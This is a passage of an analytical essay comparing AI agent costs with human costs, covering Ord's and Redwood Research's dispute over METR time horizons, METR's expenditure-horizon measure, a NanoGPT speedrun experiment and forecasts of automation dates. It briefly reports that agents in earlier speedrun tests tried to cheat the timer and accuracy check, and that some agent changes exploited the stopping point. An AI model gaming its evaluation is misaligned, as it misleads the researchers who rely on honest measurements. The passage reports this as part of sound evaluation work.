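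Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord concluded that METR's trend was partly due to growth in inference spending that couldn't continue. If the pattern held, each new horizon would be impractically expensive when a model first reached it, and real-world use would fall further behind METR's chart while buyers waited for prices to drop.

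### How much weight those figures can bear

Ord listed several weaknesses himself. The chart covered only a few models, he didn't calculate trend lines or correlations, and he plotted hourly cost against time horizon rather than against release date.

The missing release dates matter a lot for the claim that costs are rising. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out in 2024 and Grok 4 in July 2025, yet they share the lowest hourly cost in the table, so progress between them did not raise that cost. The two models with high costs, o3 and GPT-5, are both from OpenAI.

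They are also the two models that METR priced at o1's rates. Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's, and warned readers not to rely on the comparison with human wages. If the true prices were a fifth of o1's, both models would be cheaper than a person. GPT-5 would cost $24 an hour on two-hour tasks instead of $120, and o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon instead of $350.

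METR's later token chart includes more models, and Ord found that models with longer horizons also used more tokens. The gap between OpenAI's models and the others was smaller in tokens than in dollars, which supports the suspicion that the dollar figures were too high. But token counts alone can't show whether hourly costs rose.

By February 2026 Ord was describing the result more cautiously. He wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that METR's limited data had given him only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

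### The cost ratio near each model's horizon

The reply appeared on Redwood Research's blog, and its author linked to it in the comments on Redwood's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. The reply tests Greenblatt's distinction between longer tasks and higher cost ratios on METR's runs.

The analysis estimates a run's cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the model's list price on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. It divides the result by the human cost of the same task, which METR's data include. For each model, it then takes the median of this ratio across successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon.

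For recent leading models, the median ratio of agent cost to human cost is roughly 3%, so an agent would do an hour of a $120-an-hour person's work for $3.60. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. This held for narrower and wider ranges of task lengths and for tasks near the 80% horizon, although o1-preview and o1 looked notably more expensive on tasks near that horizon.

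Redwood Research also checked whether a few costly successes on long tasks had pushed the horizons up. If they had, the ratio of agent cost to human cost among successful runs should rise with task length, but it fell. Agents complete few long tasks, and probably the ones that happen to be cheap, so the fall doesn't show that they are more efficient on long tasks. But only successes lengthen the horizon, and the long successes in METR's data weren't expensive compared with paying a person.

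The ratio of human cost to agent cost can vary along a model's success curve. *Metrics of model ability* (2026), METR's July note on measuring capability, points out that the ratio is the same at every score only if the agent's curve is the human curve shifted sideways on a logarithmic scale. Agents' curves usually flatten sooner. The 3% figure therefore describes typical successes near the horizon, and the figure may be higher for much longer tasks or better results.

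Under Ord's half-life model, by contrast, demanding higher reliability shortens the tasks an agent can do but leaves its hourly cost unchanged. A participant in the discussion thread asked what it would cost to get 99% success from an agent that completes 70-minute tasks half the time for $100. The model implies that this agent succeeds 99% of the time on one-minute tasks, and Ord put the cost of one at $1.43, a seventieth of $100. The estimate depends on a constant failure rate, which he no longer considers likely.

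### Horizons under a spending cap

The flat cost ratio suggests that a cap on spending would do little to slow the trend, and Redwood Research tested this. For a given cap, such as a quarter of the human cost, it looked for the longest tasks that an agent had at least a 50% chance of completing within the cap.

One logistic curve can't describe that chance well. An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but the share of its successes that stay under the cap rises, because the cap grows with the human cost and the cost ratio of successful runs falls. The analysis therefore fits two curves and multiplies them:

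$$P(t) = \sigma\big(\beta_1(\log h - \log t)\big)\times\sigma\big(\beta_2(\log t - \log a)\big)$$

The first factor is METR's usual curve for the chance of success on a task of length *t*, where *h* is the uncapped horizon. The second is the chance that a successful run stays under the cap, which is 50% for tasks of length *a*. The affordable horizon is the longest *t* for which *P*(*t*) is at least 50%.

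To illustrate how sensitive this is with invented numbers, suppose an agent has an uncapped horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier examples, and that the same share of its successes is affordable at every task length.

| Successes that stay under the cap | Affordable 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 3.1 hours |
| 70% | 1.4 hours |
| 55% | 17 minutes |
| 50% or fewer | none |

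A cap has little effect if it rules out a tenth of the successes, but it leaves no affordable horizon if it rules out half. The tightest cap in the analysis is 1/32 of human cost, or 3.1%, which is close to the typical cost ratio. A model with a median cost ratio of 3.1% near its horizon would exceed that cap in half of its successes and drop out of the trend.

Some models dropped out under the tighter caps, but enough recent ones remained to fit a trend. For models released after 2024, the 50% time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of the human cost. The 80% horizon doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. For example, tightening the cap from 1/4 to 1/32 shortened Claude Opus 4's horizon only modestly.

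Dropping the expensive models leaves fewer data points, so the doubling time under the tightest cap is less certain. Dropping them doesn't otherwise undermine the comparison, because a buyer with a tight budget needs only one good, cheap model at any given time.

Capped and uncapped horizons can differ in length even though their doubling times are similar. A cap that halved every model's horizon would leave the doubling time unchanged but delay each milestone by one doubling, or about three months at this pace.

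### The price of a four-hour task on a 1.6-hour horizon

The two methods give very different figures for GPT-5. In the data Redwood Research used, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Under Ord's method, GPT-5's horizon reaches that range only when the limit is more than $10 per task.

This is because the limit applies to every task in the suite. A fitted horizon of 1.6 hours depends partly on successes at much longer tasks, because each one shifts the logistic curve to the right. If the limit is too low for the agent to finish those tasks, they count as failures and the horizon shrinks.

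Suppose an agent always costs $4 for each hour a person would need to do the task. It has a horizon of 1.6 hours and completes some four-hour tasks for $16 each. With a $10 limit, those four-hour successes become failures, and the measured horizon drops below 1.6 hours. It returns to 1.6 hours only when the limit reaches $16. Dividing $16 by 1.6 hours gives $10 an hour, two and a half times the agent's actual rate of $4.

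To see whether this happens in practice, Redwood Research raised GPT-5's spending limit in steps. At each step it removed the new successes from one range of task lengths and refitted the curve to measure how much those successes had lengthened the horizon. Below $1, most of the growth came from tasks shorter than 16 minutes. Above $10, as the horizon rose from about two hours toward its plateau of 3.5 hours, the growth came mainly from tasks of four to 16 hours. GPT-5's horizon is longer on METR's larger task suite than the original estimate of two hours and 17 minutes.

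The analysis then applied a simplified version of Ord's method to all its models, using the limit at which each reached 95% of its full horizon. The hourly costs ranged from $5 to $59. They were 9 to 64 times the median cost per human hour of successful runs near the horizon.

The mismatch between 4 hours and 1.6 hours accounts for a factor of only 2.5. The rest probably comes mostly from variation between runs. The limit has to be high enough for the most expensive successes that support the horizon, while the median describes a typical success. Buyers pay for what each run uses, not the limit, so Ord's figure is a poor estimate of the bill. When a few runs are very expensive, the average is a better estimate of the bill than the median, but Redwood Research found that the average was also much lower than the figure from Ord's method.

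Even with the inflated figures, the most expensive model would cost $59 an hour, about half of the $120 that Ord's chart gives for a software engineer. His finding that some agents had reached human prices therefore depended heavily on the price estimates for OpenAI's models, not only on his way of dividing cost by horizon.

His method does answer the narrower question of how high a single dollar limit must be for an evaluator to see a model's full horizon. That limit can be large even when the agent is cheap compared with a person. If an agent spends $15 to complete a four-hour task, the limit must be at least $15, but that is only 3% of the $480 a person would charge.

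### Testing the 3% figure

The reply has weaknesses of its own, and they affect the level of the cost ratio more than its trend.

The most important limitation of the 3% figure is that it counts only successful runs. At the 50% horizon, about half of all attempts fail, and the buyer pays for those too. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, the cost per success rises from 3% to 6% of a person's cost. If a failed run costs five times as much, because the agent keeps trying until it runs out of tokens, the cost per success is 18%. The agent would cost as much as a person only if a failed run cost about 32 times as much as a successful one.

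Redwood Research repeated its analysis with failed runs included. The median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, and hardly changed for most other models. There was still no upward trend. This is reassuring, but a few very expensive failures could raise the cost per success without moving the median.

Counting only successes also leaves out the tasks an agent never solves, which for GPT-5 were about a third of those near its original horizon. This should distort the results about equally for each model, because every model fails around half the time at its own 50% horizon. That is a good reason to trust the flat trend more than the 3% figure.

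The prices are rough because METR's data include only the total number of tokens in a run, so the analysis uses the simple average of the prices for reading and writing. The 200-step run in the earlier example cost $61, nearly all of it for reading, but would cost $181 at the average price of $9 per million tokens. The method would make agents look up to three times too expensive if METR's totals count every rereading of the record, and discounts for repeated text would widen the error. Redwood Research checked its estimates against the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks, and they were reasonably close.

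List prices add some more error. OpenRouter's prices for Claude Sonnet 3.5 were twice Anthropic's own, and the analysis used o1's price for o1-preview. It also left out some GPT-4 and o1-preview runs that had no token counts. Mistakes of this size could easily turn 3% into 1.5% or 6%.

The models are harder to compare because METR picks a scaffold for each one, such as its own Triframe or the companies' Claude Code and Codex, and some scaffolds use many more tokens than others. If newer models ran in scaffolds that use fewer tokens, that could hide a rise in what the models would cost under identical conditions. Buyers can use those scaffolds too, so the savings count when judging affordability, but it would be wrong to credit the whole result to the models.

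The spending caps have the same drawback as METR's cost charts, because Redwood Research applied them to finished runs by agents that had not been told of a cap. The capped horizons are therefore probably too short. The effect on the doubling time is less clear. If newer agents are better at working to a budget, the horizons they can reach under a cap are growing faster than the analysis suggests.

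An employer would also find it harder to set such a cap than an analyst working with METR's data would. To limit an agent to 1/32 of human cost, the employer must estimate, before anyone has done the work, how long a person would take. Overestimating that time by a factor of four would raise the cap to 1/8 of human cost, which is still cheap. Underestimating it by the same factor would lower the cap to 1/128, and the agent would probably fail tasks it could have completed at a small fraction of human cost.

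The choice of human affects the cost ratio more than any of these technical points. An agent that costs 3% as much as a newcomer costs 15 to 54% as much as an insider who works five to 18 times faster for the same wage. If there are as many failed runs as successful ones, and they cost the same, including them doubles the range to between 30 and 108%. Agents on METR's tasks are clearly much cheaper than a newcomer, but they may not be cheaper than the person who wrote the code.

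All of these figures leave out human review. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, so no one needs to check a successful run. In GDPval, expert review came to 24% of the cost of doing the work, while the agent itself would cost 3%.

### How large a rise the data could hide

Even if these price estimates are wrong by a factor of two or three, the errors are too small to hide the kind of increase that would make METR's trend badly misleading. In the earlier example where higher spending drove most of the trend, the cost ratio rose about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a ratio of 3% today would have been about 0.2% a year ago and 0.02% the year before.

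A small increase is harder to rule out. Growth of 50% a year in the cost ratio might well go undetected, because the prices are rough and the scaffolds are mixed. That growth would account for about 9% of the measured doublings if the elasticity were 1/3, and 27% if it were 0.6, which is close to AISI's cybersecurity results. At that rate, the ratio would take more than eight years to rise from 3% to parity.

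The evidence therefore favors Redwood Research's view that rising cost ratios were not the main driver of METR's trend up to early 2026, at least on software tasks with automatic scoring. These data don't establish its further claim that cost isn't an additional bottleneck beyond capability, because they don't cover review, work by insiders or tasks that take weeks.

It also argues that larger budgets could only bring automation forward compared with METR's trend, since companies could spend more than 3% if that made agents more capable. This follows if the ratio has been flat and stays flat as tasks get longer. If the cost ratio rises on week-long tasks, agents would need some of that extra spending just to stay on the trend.

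### Where the two sides still disagree

Ord commented on an earlier draft of the reply but doesn't seem to have published an answer to it. His February 2026 replies address Greenblatt's earlier argument. In them, he accepted a flaw in METR's curves that particularly weakens his sweet spot estimates, since the sweet spots lie at low budgets.

In the same exchange under Redwood Research's post, Ord wrote that even if each new model is better than the last at every budget, both its sweet spot and its saturation point can become more expensive per hour. Despite the criticism, he is right about the saturation point. Suppose an old model stops improving at a one-hour horizon, which costs $10. A new model reaches one hour for $5 but keeps improving until it reaches four hours for $100. The hourly cost at saturation has risen from $10 to $25, although the new model can do everything the old one could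 for half the price.

The hourly cost at the sweet spot, the budget where that cost is lowest, can't rise if the new model's horizon is at least as long as the old one's at every budget. The new model's hourly cost is then no higher at any budget, including the old model's sweet spot. A real rise in the lowest hourly cost would therefore mean that the new model had a shorter horizon at some budgets. METR's curves for OpenAI's models do cross in this way, with o1 doing better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets, but cutting the runs short may explain some of that.

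The example with the two models also separates several questions that the debate tends to run together.

| Question | Best available answer |
|---|---|
| What does a typical success near the horizon cost, compared with a person? | About 3%, before failures and review |
| Is that ratio rising with each new model? | No visible rise on METR's tasks |
| How high a limit does an evaluator need to see the full horizon? | Much higher than the typical cost per task |
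| What does a fixed level of ability cost as time passes? | Less each year |

Ord and Redwood Research directly contradict each other only on the second question. Their dollar figures also differ, but both could be right for the same model because one is a spending limit and the other is a typical bill.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that the cost of using a model can be significant in the short run, but argues that the burden doesn't last. All the models in Ord's analysis were state of the art when they came out, so his comparison leaves out how much cheaper the same performance becomes afterward. One reason it gets cheaper is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the reasoning of a larger one.

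Ord would probably agree with much of this, since he expected buyers to wait for prices to fall. The disagreement is over whether the wait gets longer. If agents reach each new time horizon at the same cost relative to people, the wait stays the same or disappears. It grows only if each new horizon starts out relatively more expensive than the last, which is the part of Ord's argument with the weakest evidence.

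In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's horizons kept growing in 2026 partly because of higher inference spending, which would hardly show up as a problem on a benchmark that ignores cost. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward. The rapid growth that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but also with a flat cost ratio and continued improvement in the models.

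### What the newest models cost

Neither analysis covers the harder tasks that METR introduced in November 2026. At $120 an hour, a person would cost $3,240 for a 27-hour task. If a successful agent run still costs 3% as much, it would cost about $97. If it typically costs $1,000, the ratio has risen about tenfold. Even rough token counts for these runs would be enough to distinguish between these two cases.

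Some evidence from other tests of late-2026 models suggests that the ratio of AI cost to human cost is low and stable. In the coding tests by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra cost about 17% less to run than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did the same tasks, so the ratio was also about 17% lower for GPT-6 Astra.

An expert needs 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges (simulated networks). At $120 an hour, that time would cost $2,400. If a person would need at least as long for the harder range that the Astra models solved, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 is at most 7% of the human cost, and GPT-6 Astra's $429 is at most 18%. These comparisons are rough because nobody has timed a person on the harder range and the models started with more access than AISI intended.

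Spending on agents inside AI companies can look much more alarming. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. A person at $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day, so the agents cost up to 24 times as much.

That comparison is misleading unless we know how much work the agents did. To cost the same as people, they would have to replace 192 hours of human work a day, the output of 24 people. At a cost ratio of 3%, $23,000 would buy about 6,400 hours of human work, or 800 working days. A researcher who runs hundreds of agents at once could plausibly get any amount of work between those figures, and may also be using them for experiments that no one would pay a person to do.

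Failed attempts probably account for much of what agents cost. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. If every attempt at those coding tasks costs the same and a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, each success costs four times as much as a single attempt on average. An agent that costs 3% as much as a person per attempt would then cost 12% as much per success, but people would still have to do the tasks that the agent fails every time.

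## The budget at which a person becomes the better buy

A cost ratio compares what an agent and a person each cost to finish the same task. But much AI research has no fixed endpoint, because a team that wants its models to train faster can always look for another 1% speedup. For such work, the choice between an agent and a person depends on how much improvement each delivers for the money. METR's *Expenditure Horizon*, published in July 2026, proposes a way to measure this.

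### Where the two curves cross

Picture a chart with spending on the horizontal axis and improvement on the vertical axis. One curve shows how much a person achieves with each budget, and another shows the same for an agent. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the curves cross, where both achieve the same improvement for the same money. With less money than that, the agent is the better buy, and with more, the person is. In *Metrics of model ability*, METR gives the formula

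$$x^* = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

Here $s_A(x)$ is the agent's score after spending *x*, and $s_H(x)$ is the person's. The sup is the upper end of the range of budgets at which the agent at least matches the person. Spending should include wages, tokens and computing time for experiments.

Suppose a person needs $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. An agent finds nothing until it has spent $800, then finds a 1.2% improvement and nothing more. A person would need $3,000 to achieve the same improvement, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000.

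A buyer who spends the full $3,000 on the agent gains nothing by it, since a person would have achieved as much. The benefit comes from stopping at $800 and keeping the other $2,200. METR calls this the cost saving, and it is the largest gap between what a person would charge for an improvement and what the agent spent on it:

$$\Delta x = \max_{x \ge 0}\,\{\,s_H^{-1}(s_A(x)) - x\,\}$$

The term $s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))$ is the amount a person would need to spend to match the agent's score. If the agent had reached its 1.2% only after spending $2,900, the horizon would still be $3,000, but the saving would be $100. The saving can never exceed the horizon. The saving is closer to what an employer cares about, but METR reports the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

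Both measures use the size of an improvement, whereas a time horizon is based only on passes and failures. Evaluators therefore need fewer runs to tell two agents apart with either measure.

### Why agents fall behind

The curves cross only if the agent's returns shrink faster than the person's. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR introduced in 2024, agents beat human experts at small budgets and lost to them at large ones. METR notes that PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents reproduce published AI research, showed the same pattern. Neither benchmark used the crossing point to rate agents, and RE-Bench's cost comparison left out the computing time for experiments.

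Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation. They treat possible improvements as apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, while an agent picks faster for the money but reaches only the lowest ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The agent can reach a share λ of the apples. We spend $x_H$ on people and $x_A$ on agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples per unit of spending. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

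Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples. A person finds about 1% of the remaining apples for each $1,000 spent, and the agent works ten times as fast on the ones it can reach.

| Budget | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $20,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $34,000 | 29% | 29% |
| $100,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon is about $34,000. Running the agent a second time for another $34,000 would add only 1% of the apples, because it has already picked nearly all the apples it can reach. A person given the same additional budget would add about 20%. This is why an agent that matches a person at some budget can't match two people at twice that budget.

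The best plan is to start with the agent and switch to people once the next dollar buys as much from either. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives the amount to spend on the agent:

$$x_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\left[\ln\left(\frac{r_A}{r_H} - 1\right) + \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right]$$

In the example, a person becomes the better buy at about $13,500, when the agent has picked 22% of the apples. A person would need about $25,100 to pick as many, so using the agent up to that point saves $11,600, a third of the horizon.

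Making the agent cheaper saves the buyer more on the work it can already do, but hardly changes how soon the buyer needs a person. Halving the agent's costs would raise the saving from $11,600 to about $20,000 but the horizon only from $34,000 to $36,000. Doubling the share of the apples it can reach, from 30% to 60%, would raise the horizon to about $92,000.

Real optimization work has produced results like this. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune a program for training a small language model. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found around 20 that helped, for a total improvement of about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes when tuning the program by hand, but didn't consider them novel research.

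The model is hard to test because it defines a low apple as whatever the agent can find, so the only way to learn λ is to run the agent. It also assumes that people find low and high apples at the same rate and that a human discovery never opens up new work for agents. METR uses the model as a guide to what to expect and doesn't rely on its exact form.

### What a 1% speedup costs a person

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Some of their ideas spread well beyond the contest, including Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun and now used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

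To find out how long this progress took, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The six took 142 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the hours involved. Claude's estimates for recent records averaged 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates for the six records with contributor reports were well below the reported hours. METR corrected for this by multiplying Claude's estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. By the same method, all 82 records took about 1,650 hours, or roughly $250,000 at the same rate.

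The correction is very uncertain because it is based on only six records. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.07 to 2.62, which corresponds to a range of about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. The hourly wage is equivalent to a salary of $300,000, which METR considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher, though AI companies may pay much more.

The true human cost is probably higher than $2,500. METR left out around 500 hours that one contributor had spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. Including this kind of time for everyone would roughly double the cost. METR also left out research that contributors borrowed from elsewhere. Early records cost only about $200 per 1%, largely because contributors applied techniques that other people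 had already developed.

The cost per 1% improvement hardly changed as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR found this surprising, since improvements usually get harder to find, and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. But the steady cost makes a straight line a reasonable description of human progress near the current record, which is enough for the comparison.

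### Six agents on the speedrun

METR gave each of six AI models one run, with up to $10,000 for tokens and computing over five days. The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. METR chose a late record because agents that started from an older one seemed to remember later improvements from their training data. It also kept the timer and accuracy check out of the agents' reach because agents in earlier versions of the test had tried to cheat.

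Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will keep some that were only lucky. METR therefore took every version that seemed to make progress and reran it more than 40 times. All of the progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speedup of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds. GPT-5.5's speedup was about 1%, and its horizon was $2,300. Each model was run only once, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

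The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two models' ideas were good enough to merge into the official code. Those ideas accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. At $2,500 per 1% of speedup, a person could have produced that part of the speedup for about $2,250 in Opus 4.8's case and $1,250 in GPT-5.5's.

The maintainer rejected changes that exploited the exact stopping point, such as freezing part of the model once it had almost reached the target. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs", which made this program faster but would be less useful for other models. The best idea came from GPT-5.5, which studied where each training step lost time and then rewrote the code that feeds data to the chips.

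People have also gained a lot from simple changes. In an earlier note on the speedrun, METR found that shallow and moderately deep ideas accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold total speedup. Four of the first 77 records were credited to an AI agent alongside a human. None of the four involved a deep idea, but they looked much like other recent records, and four is too few to show that agents are worse than people at finding deep ideas. One of those agents found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting for months.

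A horizon of $3,300 is equivalent to 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour. Cunningham and Shetty had guessed from looser evidence that agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of professional work on such problems. The $3,300 is 1.3% of the $250,000 that METR estimates people put into the speedrun. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far made little difference to progress on NanoGPT. The experiment didn't test people working with agents, and together they might do better than either alone.

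### Experiments cost more than tokens

In most of the runs, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost. METR's scaffold gave each agent 32 chips for the whole run, while human contributors often worked on a single chip and used eight chips only for final tests. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

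By definition, an agent's total cost at the expenditure horizon equals the human cost. If the split between tokens and experiments was the same at that point, tokens alone cost 10 to 30% as much as the human, compared with about 3% for typical successes on METR's task suite. The difference is partly because the 3% excludes failed runs, while the speedrun figures include all failed attempts. Even so, an agent that looks very cheap on tasks with a defined endpoint may not be cheap at research, especially once it needs to run its own experiments.

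METR acknowledges that its scaffold was inefficient but argues that cheaper runs wouldn't change the horizons dramatically. Whether that is right depends on the human cost, and METR recalculated the horizons for three values of it. The last column divides Opus 4.8's horizon by the human cost to show the speedup the agent had achieved by that point.

| Human cost per 1% | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's horizon | Opus 4.8's speedup at its horizon |
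|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 | 0.12% |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 | 1.4% |

Opus 4.8's speedup barely grows between the last two rows, because the agent had already found nearly everything it would find. The horizon there rises almost in proportion to the human cost. If the human cost is really $5,000, as the missing hours suggest, the horizon is about $7,000. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit on each run, so it probably rests on the assumption that the agent would have found little more with extra money.

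The same table shows what a better scaffold could achieve. Making experiments free would cut the cost of Opus 4.8's run by roughly three quarters. If every cost in the run fell by that much, its horizon at $2,500 per 1% would be a quarter of $14,400, or $3,600. That is barely more than the current $3,300, so METR's argument holds. But if a person can find 1% for $1,000, cutting the agent's costs by a factor of ten would raise its horizon from $120 to $1,440, and expensive experiments would be the main reason for its poor result.

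Other problems could bias the horizons in either direction. Record 78 already included some improvements by agents, which left fewer easy improvements to find and probably shortens the horizons. METR also doesn't know whether the companies had trained their models on the speedrun. Such training could make an agent look strong at first, or leave it with few further improvements to find.

The results are also becoming dated, since stronger models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have appeared. If expenditure horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have, the $3,300 horizon in July would have grown to about $8,000 by early December. But the two measures may well grow at different rates, and an agent's expenditure horizon could grow much faster if it gets better at using large budgets.

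### When the curves stop crossing

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes two ways in which agents can catch up with people. A new model can start from a higher level, or it can gain more from each increase in its budget. To see the difference, suppose both curves are straight lines when the budget is on a logarithmic scale. Each line has a starting level *a* and a slope *b*, the number of points gained when the budget grows tenfold. The lines meet where

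$$a_A + b_A\log_{10}x^* = a_H + b_H\log_{10}x^* \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log_{10} x^* = \frac{a_A - a_H}{b_H - b_A}$$

The numerator is the agent's lead at a budget of $1. The denominator is the difference in slope, which is how many more points the person gains than the agent from each tenfold increase in budget. If the agent leads by 30 points and the difference in slope is 10 points, the lines cross at $1,000. The table shows what happens if each new model either adds three points to the lead or takes two points off the difference in slope.

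| Model | Horizon if the starting level rises | Horizon if the slope rises |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Second | $2,000 | $5,600 |
| Third | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| Fourth | $7,900 | $32 million |
| Fifth | $16,000 | $1 quadrillion |
| Sixth | $32,000 | none |

If the starting level rises from model to model, the expenditure horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate and can do so indefinitely. There is always some budget at which a person becomes the better buy, although it may eventually be more than anyone would spend. If the slope rises instead, the horizon grows faster and faster, until the sixth model gains as much from extra money as a person does. The two lines are then parallel and never cross, so the horizon has no finite value, even though the agent is still only 30 points ahead.

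The measure becomes unreliable well before that point, because a small error in either slope changes the answer enormously. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives a parallel example from METR's time-horizon data, comparing success rates across task lengths instead of improvement across budgets. The human testers' success rates fell more slowly with task length than the models' did, so the paper looked for the length at which the testers became more reliable than each model.

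The crossing came at 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. The fitted slopes were −0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, −0.40 for Opus 4.5 and −0.38 for the human testers. Opus 4.5 had a slightly lower starting level than earlier models, so the jump in its crossing point came entirely from its slope.

As with the speedrun, the figure for Opus 4.5 depends as much on the estimate of human ability as on the agent. METR has said that its human testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and the fitted curve puts their chance of success on a 16-hour task at only 22%. If better-motivated people would succeed 50% of the time, the crossing for Opus 4.5 falls from 845,000 years to 36 minutes, slightly below the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

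Extending an exponential trend can therefore underestimate future progress as well as overestimate it. If new models mainly improve their starting level, extending the trend is reasonable. If they mainly improve their slope, agents will overtake people at every budget sooner than extending the trend would imply. The same analysis found that the crossing point had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% time horizon over the same period. It also found that a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date fitted better than an exponential. That finding was sensitive to which models the analysis included, and the slopes improved only unevenly.

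The speedrun gives some sign of rising slopes. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 gained nothing from extra spending, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving into the thousands of dollars. But these newer agents were still far from matching people's returns, because each doubling of their spending added about the same speedup, whereas a person who spends twice as much gets about twice the speedup. In the apple-picking model, an agent matches people's returns only when it can find every kind of improvement that a person can. In the earlier example, even an agent that could reach 99% of the apples would have a finite horizon of about $460,000.

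An agent's reach may grow faster once agents work on AI research. Cunningham and Shetty sketch a model in which each generation's reach depends on the improvements found so far. If a small increase in reach exposes *f* new improvements per unit of added reach, and each improvement adds β to the next generation's reach, then the next generation's reach grows by β*f* times the original increase. Progress can sustain itself without people when β*f* is above 1, and it slows when there are too few improvements just beyond the agent's current reach. Cunningham and Shetty describe the model as a proof of concept and don't estimate β or *f*.

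If agents match people's returns, evaluators can still measure how much cheaper agents are by reporting what an agent spends per 1% of improvement, or the ratio of human to agent cost for the same result. Neither measure needs a crossing point. METR notes that if agents beat people at every budget across all the main parts of AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. Beating people at every budget on a small contest like the speedrun would be much weaker evidence, because experiments on large models cost far more, and learning whether an idea works can take millions of dollars of training.

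## When affordable automation would follow capability

An agent may be able to do a kind of work months or years before it can do it more cheaply than a person, or it may be cheaper from the start. Extrapolating from capability alone gives the date when agents can first do the work. Any further wait for affordable automation depends on the ratio of agent cost to human cost at that date and on how quickly the agent's cost falls afterward.

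### The dates from capability alone

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If that trend continues, the number of months until the horizon reaches *H* hours is

$$m = 3.6\,\log_2\frac{H}{27}$$

A working month (167 hours) is 2.6 doublings away, or about 9.5 months, which puts it in early September 2027. A working year (2,000 hours) is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months, which puts it around the start of October 2028. Both waits would change under other assumptions.

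| Assumption | Months to a working month | Months to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 9.5 | 22 |
| True horizon 2.3 times longer | 5 | 18 |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter | 14 | 27 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 18 | 31 |
| Doubling time 10% longer | 10 | 25 |
| Doubling every seven months | 18 | 43 |

The factor of 2.3 is the shift that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in the human times, and it moves both dates by about four months. The row for 80% success is based on an 80% horizon that is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which adds about eight months to each wait. An error in the doubling time moves later dates further. For example, a return to the seven-month pace of the 2025 paper would delay the working-month horizon by nine months and the working-year horizon by 21.

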